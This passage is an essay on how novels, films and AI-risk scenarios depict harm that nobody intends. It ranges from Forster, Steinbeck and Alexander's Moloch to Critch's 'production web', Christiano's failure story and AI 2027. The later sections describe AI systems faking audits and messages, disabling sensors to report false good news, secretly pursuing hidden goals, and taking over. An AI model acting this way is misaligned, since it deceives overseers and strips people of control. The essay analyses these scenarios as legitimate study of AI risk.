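### Why *Game of Thrones* went wrong

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offers a broader explanation for changes like these in *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones*, which she wrote for Scientific American's blog network in 2019. More than 17 million people watched the season's opening, and many of them hated what followed. Most critics blamed plot holes and hurried writing. Tufekci agreed that the writing was bad but thought the kind of storytelling had also changed.

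She calls the earlier kind sociological. Its characters have their own wishes and make their own choices, but institutions, incentives and events shape both. The characters then convince themselves that what suits them is right. A viewer can imagine making the same choices in their position, even terrible ones. In psychological storytelling, a character's personality explains nearly everything, and viewers follow a hero they love or an antihero they hate.

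One sign of the difference is whether a story can continue after its major characters die. *Game of Thrones* built its first season around Ned Stark and then killed him off, and the story continued because it had never depended on him alone. *The Wire*, a series about Baltimore, also killed off major characters regularly. Tufekci sees an institution, such as the docks, the schools or the press, as the real star of each season.

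Tufekci's best example is Daenerys Targaryen, who starts out freeing slaves and ends by burning a city that has already surrendered. Tufekci thinks George R. R. Martin, who wrote the novels, almost certainly gave the showrunners this ending. It could have been an excellent one. Daenerys had won season after season with dragons and war, and the audience could have watched those tools change her. Instead, an adviser remarks that the gods toss a coin whenever a Targaryen is born. One of the showrunners explained that she decided on the spot to burn the city, when she saw the castle her family had built.

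The same massacre could belong to either kind of story. A writer can keep the villain and the climax and still explain events structurally, as long as the audience sees what pushed the villain to act. A film about AI developers could end with a chief executive releasing a dangerous model and still be sociological, if most of the film showed rivals, investors and governments narrowing his choices. Viewers might even feel that they would have done the same.

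The show's other great threat is the Night King, who leads an army of the dead. Tufekci thinks he matters mainly for his effect on the living, whose quarrels keep them from uniting against him. Then a young woman kills him with one stab, and his whole army collapses. VIKI, Hector and the autopilot in *WALL-E* have the same weakness. Each gives an enormous problem a single part that a hero can remove, like the pacemaker cell that biologists hoped to find in slime mold.

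Tufekci, who studies the social effects of technology, believes that focusing on individuals also does damage outside fiction. Books and articles about digital technology and machine intelligence concentrate on people such as Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. She accepts that their personalities matter, but thinks replacing one of them wouldn't change the results much unless the business models, laws and incentives changed as well. She considers the inability to tell sociological stories a key reason societies are struggling to respond to these technologies.

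Her argument about *Game of Thrones* is stronger than this last claim, which she presents as something she keeps seeing in her work. She doesn't compare people who heard one kind of story with people who heard the other. Societies could be struggling for simpler reasons, such as lobbying or the difficulty of writing good laws.

She can also take the structural view too far. She argues that killing Hitler as a baby would probably not have mattered much, because a different demagogue would have taken his place. Many historians would hesitate to agree. A writer who treats everyone as replaceable can mislead an audience as badly as one who blames everything on a single villain. Such a writer can also excuse the people who are really to blame, which was Brecht's objection too.

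### Time, money, stars and something to see

Tufekci blames the writers' habits, but there are more practical explanations for what filmmakers add.

Running time is the most obvious explanation, but it doesn't account for much. Most people could read "The Evitable Conflict" aloud in less time than *I, Robot* lasts. The first season of *The Peripheral* had eight episodes but gave the jackpot only one short sequence. Time may have mattered more in *Game of Thrones*, whose last season had six episodes when most earlier ones had ten. Tufekci considers the shorter season a superficial cause, but she may dismiss it too quickly, because it takes many scenes to show power slowly corrupting a character and only one to show her losing her temper.

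Cost and stars both shaped *I, Robot*. The robots made the film expensive, so it needed a star, and having a star meant it needed more robots. In Vintar's account, nobody set out to bury the mystery under action scenes, but each decision made the next one more likely. A large budget doesn't rule out a structural story, though, at least on a subscription channel like HBO that can be patient. *Game of Thrones* was one of the most expensive shows on television, and it killed its leading man in the first season.

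Filmmakers' need to show something explains more of these cases. Hector has a face, the autopilot has a glowing red eye, and the jackpot has four exhibits. But what they show doesn't always have to be a villain. In *A House of Dynamite* (2025), the visible threat is a missile that nobody can trace to a sender. Filmmakers could therefore show a disaster or a deadline instead of somebody to blame.

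The early seasons of *Game of Thrones* are also the clearest example here of an adaptation that kept its structural causes. Those seasons still had villains and spectacle, including sadists, dragons and many murders. Tufekci credits Martin's novels and thinks the showrunners went wrong once they had no more of them to adapt. But she praises the show's sociological side through seven seasons, and it had overtaken the published novels by the sixth, so its writers evidently managed for a while without a book to follow.

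Even so, Martin's characters act out the incentives in scene after scene, by making alliances, breaking them and suffering the consequences, so a screenwriter could use what was on the page. The slow changes in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" and Gibson's *The Peripheral* happen mostly offstage, and somebody explains them afterwards. Anyone filming those stories has to invent the images, which makes a list of disasters or a computer with a face tempting. This is a guess from a few hand-picked cases, one of which turned out not to be an adaptation. A film of Vonnegut's *Player Piano* would test it well, because the novel shows its engineers and its unemployed going about their lives, and the film couldn't rely on dragons for its appeal.

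## How have writers shown harm that nobody intends?

In *Player Piano*, Vonnegut follows people through their working lives and lets the reader notice what they have lost. Other writers have used different techniques, and each makes part of the problem easy to see while distorting another part. One of the earliest is to show people depending on something until it breaks.

### Dependence, then a breakdown

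In *The Machine Stops* (1909), the English novelist E. M. Forster imagined people living alone in identical underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on music to an audience she never meets, is content. Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, climbs out through an old ventilation shaft to see the surface. The Machine's repair equipment, which looks like long white worms, drags him back. Years later he tells her that the Machine is stopping, and she laughs.

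In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the Central Committee, which supposedly runs the Machine, abolishes the respirators people need on the surface after Kuno's escape. But the narrator thinks the Committee caused this no more than kings caused wars, and that it gave way to "some invincible pressure, which came no one knew whither". Hardly anyone wants to visit the surface anymore. A few lecturers complain, until they find they can compile a good lecture on the sea from other people's lectures.

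People have also lost the skill to maintain the Machine. As each worker gets better at his own part, he understands less of his neighbor's. The people who understood the whole Machine have died, and each of their successors knows only part of the instructions they left.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the trouble starts with small faults. Strange sighs spoil Vashti's music, so she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. When she threatens to complain to the Central Committee, she is told that those complaints must also go through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. After a while she comes to hear the sighs as part of the tune. Other people get used to stinking bathwater and moldy artificial fruit. A century later, Moore and colleagues found that unusual weather also quickly comes to seem normal.

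Then one day the beds fail to appear, all over the world. Forster prepares for this earlier, when Vashti dislikes her bed but can't get a smaller one. Every bed on Earth is the same size, and offering another would mean rebuilding much of the Machine. The crowd decides that somebody is meddling with the Machine to make himself king, and wants to kill him. This is Abbott's narrative of centralized control, but here the characters believe it and the reader can see that no such man exists. They calm down when the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair, though this should frighten them more. Eventually the whole communication system fails without warning, and Vashti and Kuno die in the ruins.

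Editor Eric's *The Machine Stops* observes that Forster never goes into why the Machine fails. Forster does partly explain it, by showing that nobody understands the Machine and that it can no longer repair itself. The failure also gives the story a climax, since Vashti would have gone on lecturing if the Machine had kept working. A real, gradual loss of human influence may have no such climax. In the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence because the machines work well. A reader of Forster could easily conclude that the danger is unreliable equipment, which better engineers could fix.

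The collapse also gives people a second chance. Kuno has met survivors on the surface, and he dies believing that humanity has learned its lesson. People may not learn that lesson if their machines never break.

Forster's world is not free of cruelty either. The authorities kill babies who seem likely to grow up strong, and they punish offenders by leaving them on the surface to die. Nobody intends the final collapse, but a reader looking for a tyrant can see the Committee as one.

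### The bank as a monster

In *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), John Steinbeck has neighbors argue over who is to blame for an eviction. The novel follows the Joads, tenant farmers from Oklahoma who lose their farm during the Depression and leave for California. In chapter 5, where the Joads don't appear, men who speak for the landowners tell tenants to leave because one man on a tractor can replace a dozen families. The narrator says that some of these men are kind because they hate the job, that others have decided an owner has to be cold, and that all of them are "caught in something larger than themselves".

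In chapter 5 of John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, the men evicting tenant farmers call the bank a monster that needs profits all the time and dies if it stops growing. When the tenants object that a bank is only made of men, they reply that every man in the bank hates what it does, "and yet the bank does it". The exchange illustrates emergence, since the bank does harm that none of its members wants.

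But the people who talk about a monster have something to gain from it. Steinbeck's narrator says only that they speak *as though* the bank were a monster, and that some of them like the arithmetic because it saves them from thinking or feeling. In *It's not me, it's the monster*, Malik (2017) introduces the chapter as showing how those responsible for the evictions justified themselves. Brecht distrusted the same sort of talk.

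Steinbeck then introduces a tractor driver, the son of Joe Davis, whom the tenant knows. The driver has already filled in the well, and after dinner he will drive through the yard because he has orders to keep his line straight. He does it for three dollars a day, which feeds his family. When the tenant threatens to shoot him, the driver points out that the tenant would hang and another driver would soon knock the house down anyway. The tenant then thinks of shooting whoever gave the order, but that man had his orders from the bank, and the bank had its orders from the East. The tenant is in effect running Zwetsloot and Dafoe's thought experiment, since he imagines removing one person after another and finds that this wouldn't stop the tractor.

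He says that men made this, unlike lightning or an earthquake, and so men can change it. The monster is therefore one side of an argument in Steinbeck's book, and a reader who remembers only that side misses the reply.

Saying that a monster must have profits also doesn't explain why the bank can't wait a year for a better crop. The driver's account does explain it, because he has heard that the people in the East will close the bank if the land doesn't pay.

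Steinbeck also dealt with scale by alternating chapters about the Joads with chapters about what is happening to everyone, as San José State University's *The Grapes of Wrath* describes. Readers learn why thousands of families are leaving and then follow one of them, and neither kind of chapter needs a villain. This narrows the gap Abbott described but doesn't quite close it, because nobody traces a decision all the way from an office in the East to a yard in Oklahoma.

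### A demon's name for bad incentives

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) gives harm that nobody intends a name, Moloch. Moloch is a god of child sacrifice who appears in a poem by Allen Ginsberg as the spirit of everything inhuman about modern civilization. Alexander uses him to answer the question of who keeps things the way they are if everybody hates them.

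His simplest example is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anybody who breaks a rule, criticizes one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens, including the leaders, hate this, but none of them can safely stop.

Another of his examples is a lake shared by a thousand fish farms, each of which could earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm without a filter pollutes the lake enough to cost every farm, including itself, $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month to run.

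| Farms that run a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $700 | No such farms |
| 999 | $699 | $999 |
| 1 | A loss of $299 | $1 |
| None | No such farms | $0 |

A farmer makes $299 more by switching off his filter, whatever the others do, but if they all switch theirs off, they all end up with nothing. Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps. Competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Those who do so get ahead, the others have to follow or drop out, and in the end nobody has an advantage and the thing they valued is gone. Competition can erode oversight in much the same way.

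The table explains the trap without a demon, so it isn't obvious what Moloch adds. Alexander argues that picturing the system as somebody with a will makes it more obvious that it has none. This seems to work for some readers. A commenter on *Meditations on Moloch* came away seeing that much of what is wrong with the world is "the fault of no one". Kylescot, in *But actually, egregores*, recalls that turning these processes into a "Big Bad" made him take them more seriously, including his own social media habits. But both were enthusiastic enough to write about the essay, so they may not be typical. Ramsahoye, in *Against Agents & Alienation*, objects to treating complex systems as agents at all, whether they are called Moloch or Leviathan.

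One way to judge the name "Moloch" is to check whether an explanation still makes sense without it. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player, says that countries in an arms race do worse "because of Moloch", then immediately describes the incentives that trap them, so a listener who missed the name could still understand her. Most of Alexander's examples also make sense without the name.

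Scott Alexander's "Meditations on Moloch" ends by treating harmful incentives as a demon, though incentives have no intentions and can't be killed. Alexander writes that the present rulers of the universe want us dead and that only another god can kill Moloch. That god would be a superintelligent AI that shares human values and permanently suppresses all competition. He argues for this cure on the grounds that any government that escapes destructive competition at home still has rivals abroad. But the demon makes the cure feel like a rescue, even though an AI that nobody can ever compete with is also close to what people fear in a takeover.

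Naming a problem after a demon can also hide how much it depends on the numbers. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. Suppose this means that a farmer values a neighbor's dollar at five cents. Switching off his filter costs his neighbors $999, which he counts as about $50, so he still switches it off to save $300. He would have to value their dollars at about 30 cents to leave it on. But if the filter cost $50, five cents would be just enough. Whether a mostly selfish farmer pollutes can therefore depend on the price of the filter, and a cheaper one may solve the problem.

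### An editorial from the losing side

Ted Chiang's one-page story "Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang, 2000) shows harm that nobody intends, without a monster or a breakdown. The story, which *Nature* published in June 2000, takes the form of an editorial in a scientific journal of the future. According to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*, Chiang renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for a 2002 collection.

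The editor begins by saying that nobody has submitted original research for 25 years. Gene therapy has produced "metahumans", who are far more intelligent than other people and share their findings directly from brain to brain. Ordinary brains can't receive these findings, so human scientists interpret metahuman work instead. Some decipher rough translations of metahuman papers, and others take metahuman devices apart to learn how they work. Still others observe a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert from a distance, using a portable neutrino detector that is itself a metahuman device nobody understands.

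The editor is determined to be cheerful, pointing out that the economy is one of abundance, that humans are in no danger of extinction, and that they might even notice uses for a discovery that metahumans would overlook. The editor ends by reminding readers that humans invented the technology that produced metahumans, and that those inventors "were no smarter than we". Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment, because the scientists are safe and comfortable but no longer matter to science.

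The saddest passage is about parents. The therapy works only before an embryo's brain begins to develop, so no adult can become a metahuman. If the parents of a metahuman child allow brain-to-brain contact, the child grows incomprehensible to them. If they forbid it, the child suffers a deprivation like that of Kaspar Hauser, a German youth who claimed to have grown up in a dark cell. Almost no parents choose the therapy anymore. The editor describes all this in a few sentences, as evenly as he describes the neutrino detector.

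An invented document suits slow change because institutions do describe slow change in editorials and annual reports, usually in a reassuring tone. Chiang needs only an editor looking back over 25 years, not a turning point, and he leaves the reader to notice what the editor avoids saying. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a 4 gravitons blog post inspired by the story, calls the story's picture of science "oddly familiar".

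But the document leaves out nearly everything that happened during those years, so readers learn that humans lost science but not how, or whether they could have kept it. Chiang also removes competition, the pressure that drives most AI drift. Some people in his world compare human research to Native Americans studying how to smelt bronze when European steel tools were available. The editor replies that the comparison would fit better if humans and metahumans were competing, and sees no evidence that they are. The story is also only a page long, and readers of a three-hundred-page version would probably want something to happen.

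### The same eighteen minutes, three times

In Kathryn Bigelow's thriller *A House of Dynamite* (2025), an unknown attacker fires a nuclear missile from somewhere in the Pacific, and American officials have about 18 minutes before it reaches Chicago. AP's *In 'A House of Dynamite,' Kathryn Bigelow explores 18 minutes* explains that the screenwriter, Noah Oppenheim, tells those minutes from three perspectives, starting with missile defense and ending with the president. Looper's *A House Of Dynamite's Ending Is Going To Leave Viewers Divided* notes that each part stops just as the president is about to announce whether he will retaliate. Viewers expect the third part to reveal his decision because it follows him, but the screen goes black before the missile lands, and they never learn what he decided or who fired it.

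In Netflix Tudum's *A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE Ending Explained*, Bigelow calls the film's antagonist "the system we've built to essentially end the world on a hair-trigger". She told AP that "we are our own villain", because we invented nuclear weapons.

Repeating the same minutes lets viewers see each official twice, as a voice on someone else's call and as a person having a difficult morning. One has been up all night with a sick child. The national security adviser is having a colonoscopy, so his deputy, who is running late, has to stand in. The expert on North Korea has the day off. These are ordinary office problems, and nobody is plotting anything.

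Responsibility keeps moving upward, away from the people who know most. Oppenheim told AP that the people who practice most often for such a crisis are the lowest in rank, while only the president can decide. He and Bigelow asked a former official how much time a president or defense secretary spends training for it, and were told less than an hour. In BFI's *Shoot to thrill*, an interviewer compares the film to the philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of power as "a machinery controlled by no one", and sees the president as a mere function of the system. Bigelow wouldn't call Foucault a direct influence.

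Ready Steady Cut's *The Deliberately Inconclusive Ending Of 'A House of Dynamite'* (2025) calls the film partly a fantasy because almost everyone in the government is reasonable and competent. That is also the film's best structural argument, because Bigelow replaces fools with capable people who still have no good choice. WBUR (2025) likewise describes the events as probably the best case of a situation with no good outcomes.

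Critics disagreed mainly about the ending of *A House of Dynamite*. SlashFilm's *House Of Dynamite's Ending Will Infuriate A Lot Of People* defends it, arguing that naming an attacker would have turned the film into a story of us against them. Faux (2025) also praises it in *A radical act of cinematic restraint*. Looper finds it anticlimactic and "almost non-existent", and McCluskey (2025) puts both views in her title, *Is the Ending of 'A House of Dynamite' Brilliant or a Cop-Out?* CinemaBlend's *House Of Dynamite Ending Explained* reports that viewers also argued about it online.

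Many people still watched *A House of Dynamite*. Post Reports (2025), a Washington Post podcast, described it that November as Netflix's most-watched film in the world. In *A conversation with Kathryn Bigelow, director of A House of Dynamite* (Mecklin, 2025), Bigelow said the process of selling the film to Netflix was smooth. So a large company will pay for a thriller with no visible villain, at least when an Oscar-winning director brings it a script about a nuclear missile. The viewing figures don't show whether people liked the film, and those who hadn't read about the ending couldn't have skipped the film because of it.

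The film does have a culprit, but it hides who it is. Its characters suspect North Korea, Russia or a submarine captain whose partner has left him, and viewers can guess too. The film also compresses the danger by starting after governments have spent decades building the system that leaves a president 18 minutes to respond.

Even without a villain, viewers can look for a part to replace. Some of the public discussion soon turned to one part of that system, the missile defenses, which fail in the film. Post Reports found people debating whether real missile defenses are that inaccurate, and BuddyTV's *A House of Dynamite ending* relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon office responsible for them was displeased. Manning, in *Don't Get the Wrong Takeaway from 'A House of Dynamite'*, worried that viewers would learn the wrong lesson. In the film, the military fires two interceptors, and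 a character gives the system's accuracy as 61%. If that figure applies to each interceptor and they fail independently, both will miss about 15% of the time. If they share every flaw, both will miss 39% of the time. These details are useful for understanding missile defense, but Bigelow wanted people to think about why the missiles exist.

Showing the same events from several viewpoints would suit correlated failure very well. A director could show the morning when ten hospitals lose the same AI model, first from a ward, then from the company that supplies the model, then from the ministry that approved it. Gradual disempowerment would be much harder to dramatize this way, because hardly any short stretch of it would be worth showing three times.

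### People who take part and people who notice

In all these works, somebody adds to the harm for an understandable reason. Vashti stops complaining because nobody answers, and the tractor driver has a family to feed. The fish farmer can't afford to be the only one with a filter. Chiang's editor is trying to keep his colleagues' spirits up, and Bigelow's officials are following procedures they have practiced for years. A reader can imagine doing the same, which Tufekci considers the mark of sociological storytelling.

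Most of the works also need a witness, because people who take part in a slow change may not notice it. Kuno has stood on the surface, so he can compare it with life underground. Steinbeck's tenant remembers how his family got the land. Alexander describes looking down at Las Vegas from a tall building and feeling proud and ashamed that people could make such a thing. Chiang and Bigelow rely on the audience, who can infer what the editor does not say or remember what was happening in the other rooms.

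A character who notices the harm makes it visible to readers but can also flatter them. Most readers will side with Kuno, although many live more like Vashti. If one brave person can see the truth from the beginning, everyone else looks foolish for missing it. That would be unfair to people in the early years of AI drift, when the signs may look good.

Writers can avoid this by making the witness one of the people who cause the harm. Steinbeck's tractor driver comes close, since he knows whose yard he is about to drive through. The insurance clerk would work better because she accepted the software's advice herself. Either character needs a real choice, however small, or the story repeats the excuse of the bank's men, who say they can't control the monster. A novelist can only describe that choice, but a game can have the player make it, for example by deciding whether to drive straight through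 the yard.

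## How have AI researchers tried to tell these stories?

A few AI researchers have built games that give players choices like these, but most who wanted to explain a disaster without a villain wrote a short scenario and posted it on LessWrong or a similar forum.

### One catastrophe in four versions

Andrew Critch described his "production web" scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story begins with software that can read a company's accounts, messages and workflows and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost their whole job, including settling disputes among their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive too.

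The most automated companies can negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Some supply materials, buildings and power, and others have robots that can build almost anything. Together they need nothing from companies outside the group. Within a few years most of them have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

Goods become very cheap. The companies stop using banks because banks run by people are too slow, so regulators lose the paper trail. Courts can't help much, since under American antitrust law they look at whether consumers are worse off, and consumers aren't. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies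 eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

Until near the end, each step makes sense to the person who takes it. The manager saves time, the worker retires comfortably and the customer gets a bargain.

Critch then retold the story with different details, putting the new words in bold and crossing out the old ones so readers can see how little the changes matter.

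| | Managers first | Engineers first | Banks adapt | Digital traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First work to be automated | Management | Software engineering | Management | Negotiating deals |
| How the companies outpace banks | They switch to digital currencies | They switch to digital currencies | Some banks automate themselves | They use a new digital currency from the start |
| Why governments don't stop them | They can't follow the money | They can't follow the money | Countries with strict rules fall behind, and a shutdown would mean civil war | Nearly everyone is delighted with the results |

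People die out in all four versions of the story. Telling it in several versions is close to imagining how events could have gone differently, a technique Herman recommends for stories about large systems. Critch uses the versions to illustrate what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which keeps going if somebody drops out and doesn't depend on who plays which part. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, she catches up, and the person in front may change several times. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member to stay away. Critch thinks AI may be similar, so that fixing or shutting down one company's system could be harder, and do less good, than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

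He applies the same method to war. Two countries each build an AI system to detect an attack. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other a team of people watches its output, with public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. In both versions, a malfunction kills everyone. Adding people changes who launches the retaliation, but the policy is still to answer any attack with annihilation.

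Several colleagues told Critch that the production web reminded them of Alexander's Moloch, but he avoids turning competition into a character. He attributes the disaster both to the many companies and systems that each did some of the harm and to the pressure to produce, and he compares these explanations to chemical and biological descriptions of the same body. He wants to give all of the companies and systems a strong preference against harming people, and also to reduce the pressure to produce.

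The four versions are weak as stories because the managers and engineers are interchangeable and none of Critch's characters has a name, so a reader has no reason to care about them. Critch also wrote every version to reach the same ending, so the repetition illustrates his claim but isn't evidence for it. A fifth version in which people noticed the problem in time might have been more useful, because it would have shown where the process can be interrupted.

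The fast version, with the digital traders, is the most exciting and comes closest to having villains. Automated organizations secretly run news sites and leak information to make companies more willing to deal with them. They give homeowners free cars and yachts to keep them from objecting to falling house prices. When the organizations want the nuclear powers to disarm, they send armed drones to pressure some of the leaders. Critch sped the story up to make it easier for computer scientists to analyze, but this also made the machines' actions look much like a conspiracy.

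The hardest part to believe is that companies producing cheap goods would end up causing their customers' deaths. In the discussion that followed, Christiano asked why a company whose software really served its shareholders would use its resources against them, since it could automate just as fully and trade just as fast as any other. Part of the answer is that, in the scenario, the companies' real objectives come from training and nobody fully understands them. Critch's story therefore depends on machines with the wrong goals as well as on competition. Kulveit and colleagues later argued that people could lose their influence even without such machines.

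### Nothing ever looks wrong

Christiano posted his own version soon afterwards, in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). He narrates it as "we", and it begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories and shipping, design weapons and choose investments. People soon can't follow why a factory design is good or why a company is worth buying, so they judge by results. The products sell and their account balances go up.

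The early mishaps are easy to understand. The narrator's AI financial adviser puts money into a Ponzi scheme. The narrator's factory colludes with its auditors to report a great quarter when it brought in no revenue. In a war game, the army's drones let the enemy take a city, as long as the drones can fake the messages coming out of it. These sentences are the liveliest in any of the scenarios because they describe concrete events that affect particular people.

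People fix each problem sensibly. They penalize any system whose success later turns out to be false, put up more cameras and audit the auditors. The fixes work for a long time. But each one trains the machines to make sure that nobody reports a problem, and an absence of reports is what people want only as long as the reports are accurate. Machines also build a growing share of the cameras. Any country that paused to work out what was happening would become militarily irrelevant.

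Christiano's story includes people whose job is to raise the alarm. At first they can explain why a particular change is dangerous, and others act on their warnings. Later nobody can tell a real warning from a bogus one. Some AI auditors always find no problem, and more skeptical ones always find a problem that they can't explain in terms people understand. People stop listening. A novelist could make good use of a character who is right but can't show it.

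At the end of the story, the machines disable the sensors, fill the records with good news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Experts aren't surprised, because they can't point to one event that they should have prevented. The machines never wanted power for its own sake, but they knowingly harm people to get perfect reports, which makes them villains of a kind. Christiano said in the same discussion that every machine in his story has the wrong goals, so the story isn't about helpful machines that cause harm only through the way they interact.

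He also didn't present it as a forecast. In the story, AI is harder to align with human wishes than he expected, society handles it more competently than he expected, and the result is still worse than he expected. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He thought a messier story was also likely, in which AI systems commit fraud everywhere while people yell at each other and civilization falls apart much earlier. That story would probably make a better film, but he left it for somebody else to write.

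### Plenty without people

The writer L Rudolf L joked that a story about many actors following local incentives until they collectively lose control would put its audience to sleep. In "A Disneyland Without Children" he tried to solve this problem with the image of a wonderland that keeps growing while it slowly disfigures itself, until its riches stand over a gray, dead world. The title is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase for a future full of economic and technological marvels with nobody left to enjoy them.

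An image like this conveys the loss at once, which neither Critch nor Christiano manages, by showing the result and leaving out most of the process, much as *Fantasia* cuts from one animal to the next. Some readers noticed the gap and questioned how such an economy would work. The author thought they had a point. He thinks people have neglected the question of how far the economy's dependence on people limits this kind of catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues begin with that dependence.

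He wasn't sure the story had worked. People told him they liked it a lot, but he thought he should have made it shorter. He also wished such stories could reach people beyond LessWrong, and mentioned that many people had met the principle of least action from physics through *Arrival* (2016), the film of a Ted Chiang story. The example is less encouraging than he meant it to be, because the film drops most of the physics in Chiang's story.

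### A calendar, a cast and a vote

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, takes the opposite approach. It describes the near future month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to speed up its research while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, tries to catch up. One system, Agent-4, begins secretly working toward its own goals. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using the system. The reader can choose between two endings. In one, the race continues and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control, though only a very small group of them.

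Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* about two months before *AI 2027*. It has no characters, dates, antagonist or votes. The committee in *AI 2027* hesitates mainly because it fears DeepCent will overtake OpenBrain, so that scenario is also a fairly good story about competition eroding oversight. But its turning point suggests that a few people in a meeting could settle the matter, and gradual disempowerment has no such meeting.

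*AI 2027* almost certainly reached more people than *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its authors reported that nearly a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and *The New York Times* covered it on the day it appeared. In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* also appeared in newspapers, including in a *Guardian* essay by David Duvenaud, one of its authors.

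The villain, Agent-4, may not be the main reason for the difference, because the two works differ in almost every other way as well. Alexander already had a large readership. Kokotajlo was known for leaving OpenAI and criticizing it, and for an earlier set of predictions that had held up well. The team gave many interviews and built an attractive website, while Kulveit and colleagues wrote a dense academic paper. A catastrophe that might begin in two years is also more newsworthy than one with no date.

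Vance's reaction also suggests that readers of a takeover story can notice more than the machine. When Douthat asked about pausing, Vance worried that China might not pause too. He may have had that worry already, but it concerns the structural part of the scenario.

### Writers looking for a bad guy

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) is about a room of television writers trying to develop a villain. An executive has decided that the next season's villain will be an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and the writers have to work out what it would do. A newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning keeps explaining why the heroes would lose, while the others keep asking what the heroes are doing and whether any of this works as a story.

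*Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (2024) is an interview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Shepherd set her film in a single room, partly because she had little time, and watched *12 Angry Men* again to prepare. Watching clever people follow an argument and fail to find a way out of it had made her afraid of AI, which no spectacular film had ever done. When she discussed the subject with people outside the field, they tended to say "okay, sure" and ask what she wanted for lunch. She made the writers in the film different ages so that each part of the audience would hear somebody raise its own objection, and when she didn't understand a point herself, she gave her confusion to a character.

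A reader who knew the subject, not a studio, asked Shepherd to add villainous AI behavior to her script. An AI safety researcher had already approved the first draft with corrections. About a week before filming, Shepherd showed the script to this second reader, who found it interesting but not worrying because it left out the "treacherous turn", the idea that an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. Shepherd added a speech about this, which she admits fits less smoothly than the rest.

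Shepherd told the Future of Life Institute that people want the world to work like a story, with heroes. She thought it would be much easier to make a film about an evil American government than about one where some people are selfish and others are trying hard. This made her uneasy about any film with a message, including her own, since she knew she could make an equally good film arguing that AI is not dangerous.

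*Writing Doom* won the grand prize in a contest that the institute ran in the summer of 2024. *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the contest's page, lists more than 180 entries, nine judges, a grand prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000. In its brief, the institute asked entrants to answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" Asking what a thing is and how it threatens us invites entrants to describe an opponent, although they could also answer with a story of drift.

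In another of the institute's contests, the *Worldbuilding Competition*, 144 teams from 44 countries imagined good futures, to counter media that the institute considered "overwhelmingly dystopian". That description seems exaggerated, since about a third of the AI films in Maynard's count were dystopias. In 2025 the institute offered more than $100,000 for digital works that explore the main messages of *Keep The Future Human*, an essay against building AI that could replace people. It announced the results in *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). The essay's subject is closer to gradual disempowerment, but entrants again had to illustrate a conclusion that the sponsor had already reached, which is the kind of fiction that made Shepherd uneasy.

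None of these contests had a prompt about drift, in which people lose control even though nobody is trying to take it from them. Offering a prize for such stories would be a cheap way to find out whether writers avoid the subject because it is hard or because nobody has asked for it.

### Making the player do it

In *Universal Paperclips* (2017), a browser game by the designer Frank Lantz, the player is an AI that makes paperclips. At first the player clicks a button to make each one, then buys a machine that makes them automatically, adjusts the price and orders more wire. The player needs people's trust to get more computing power, and can earn it by curing cancer. Later the player releases drones that hypnotize the population, and people stop being part of the game. The player goes on to turn the Earth, and then the universe, into paperclips.

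Bostrom had made this example famous as a warning about a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal, so the game is a takeover story, and the player is the villain. But it is easy not to feel like one, because the screen shows a number, the player wants it to be larger, and the next upgrade is always close. It is harder to feel superior after an evening spent making paperclips than it is to look down on Vashti when reading Forster. The game also contains a small example of real drift, in that the button that makes one paperclip keeps working long after the machines have made it pointless.

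*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, does not center on a single machine. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams. Two play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policies and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen, and it may keep some of its own choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results.

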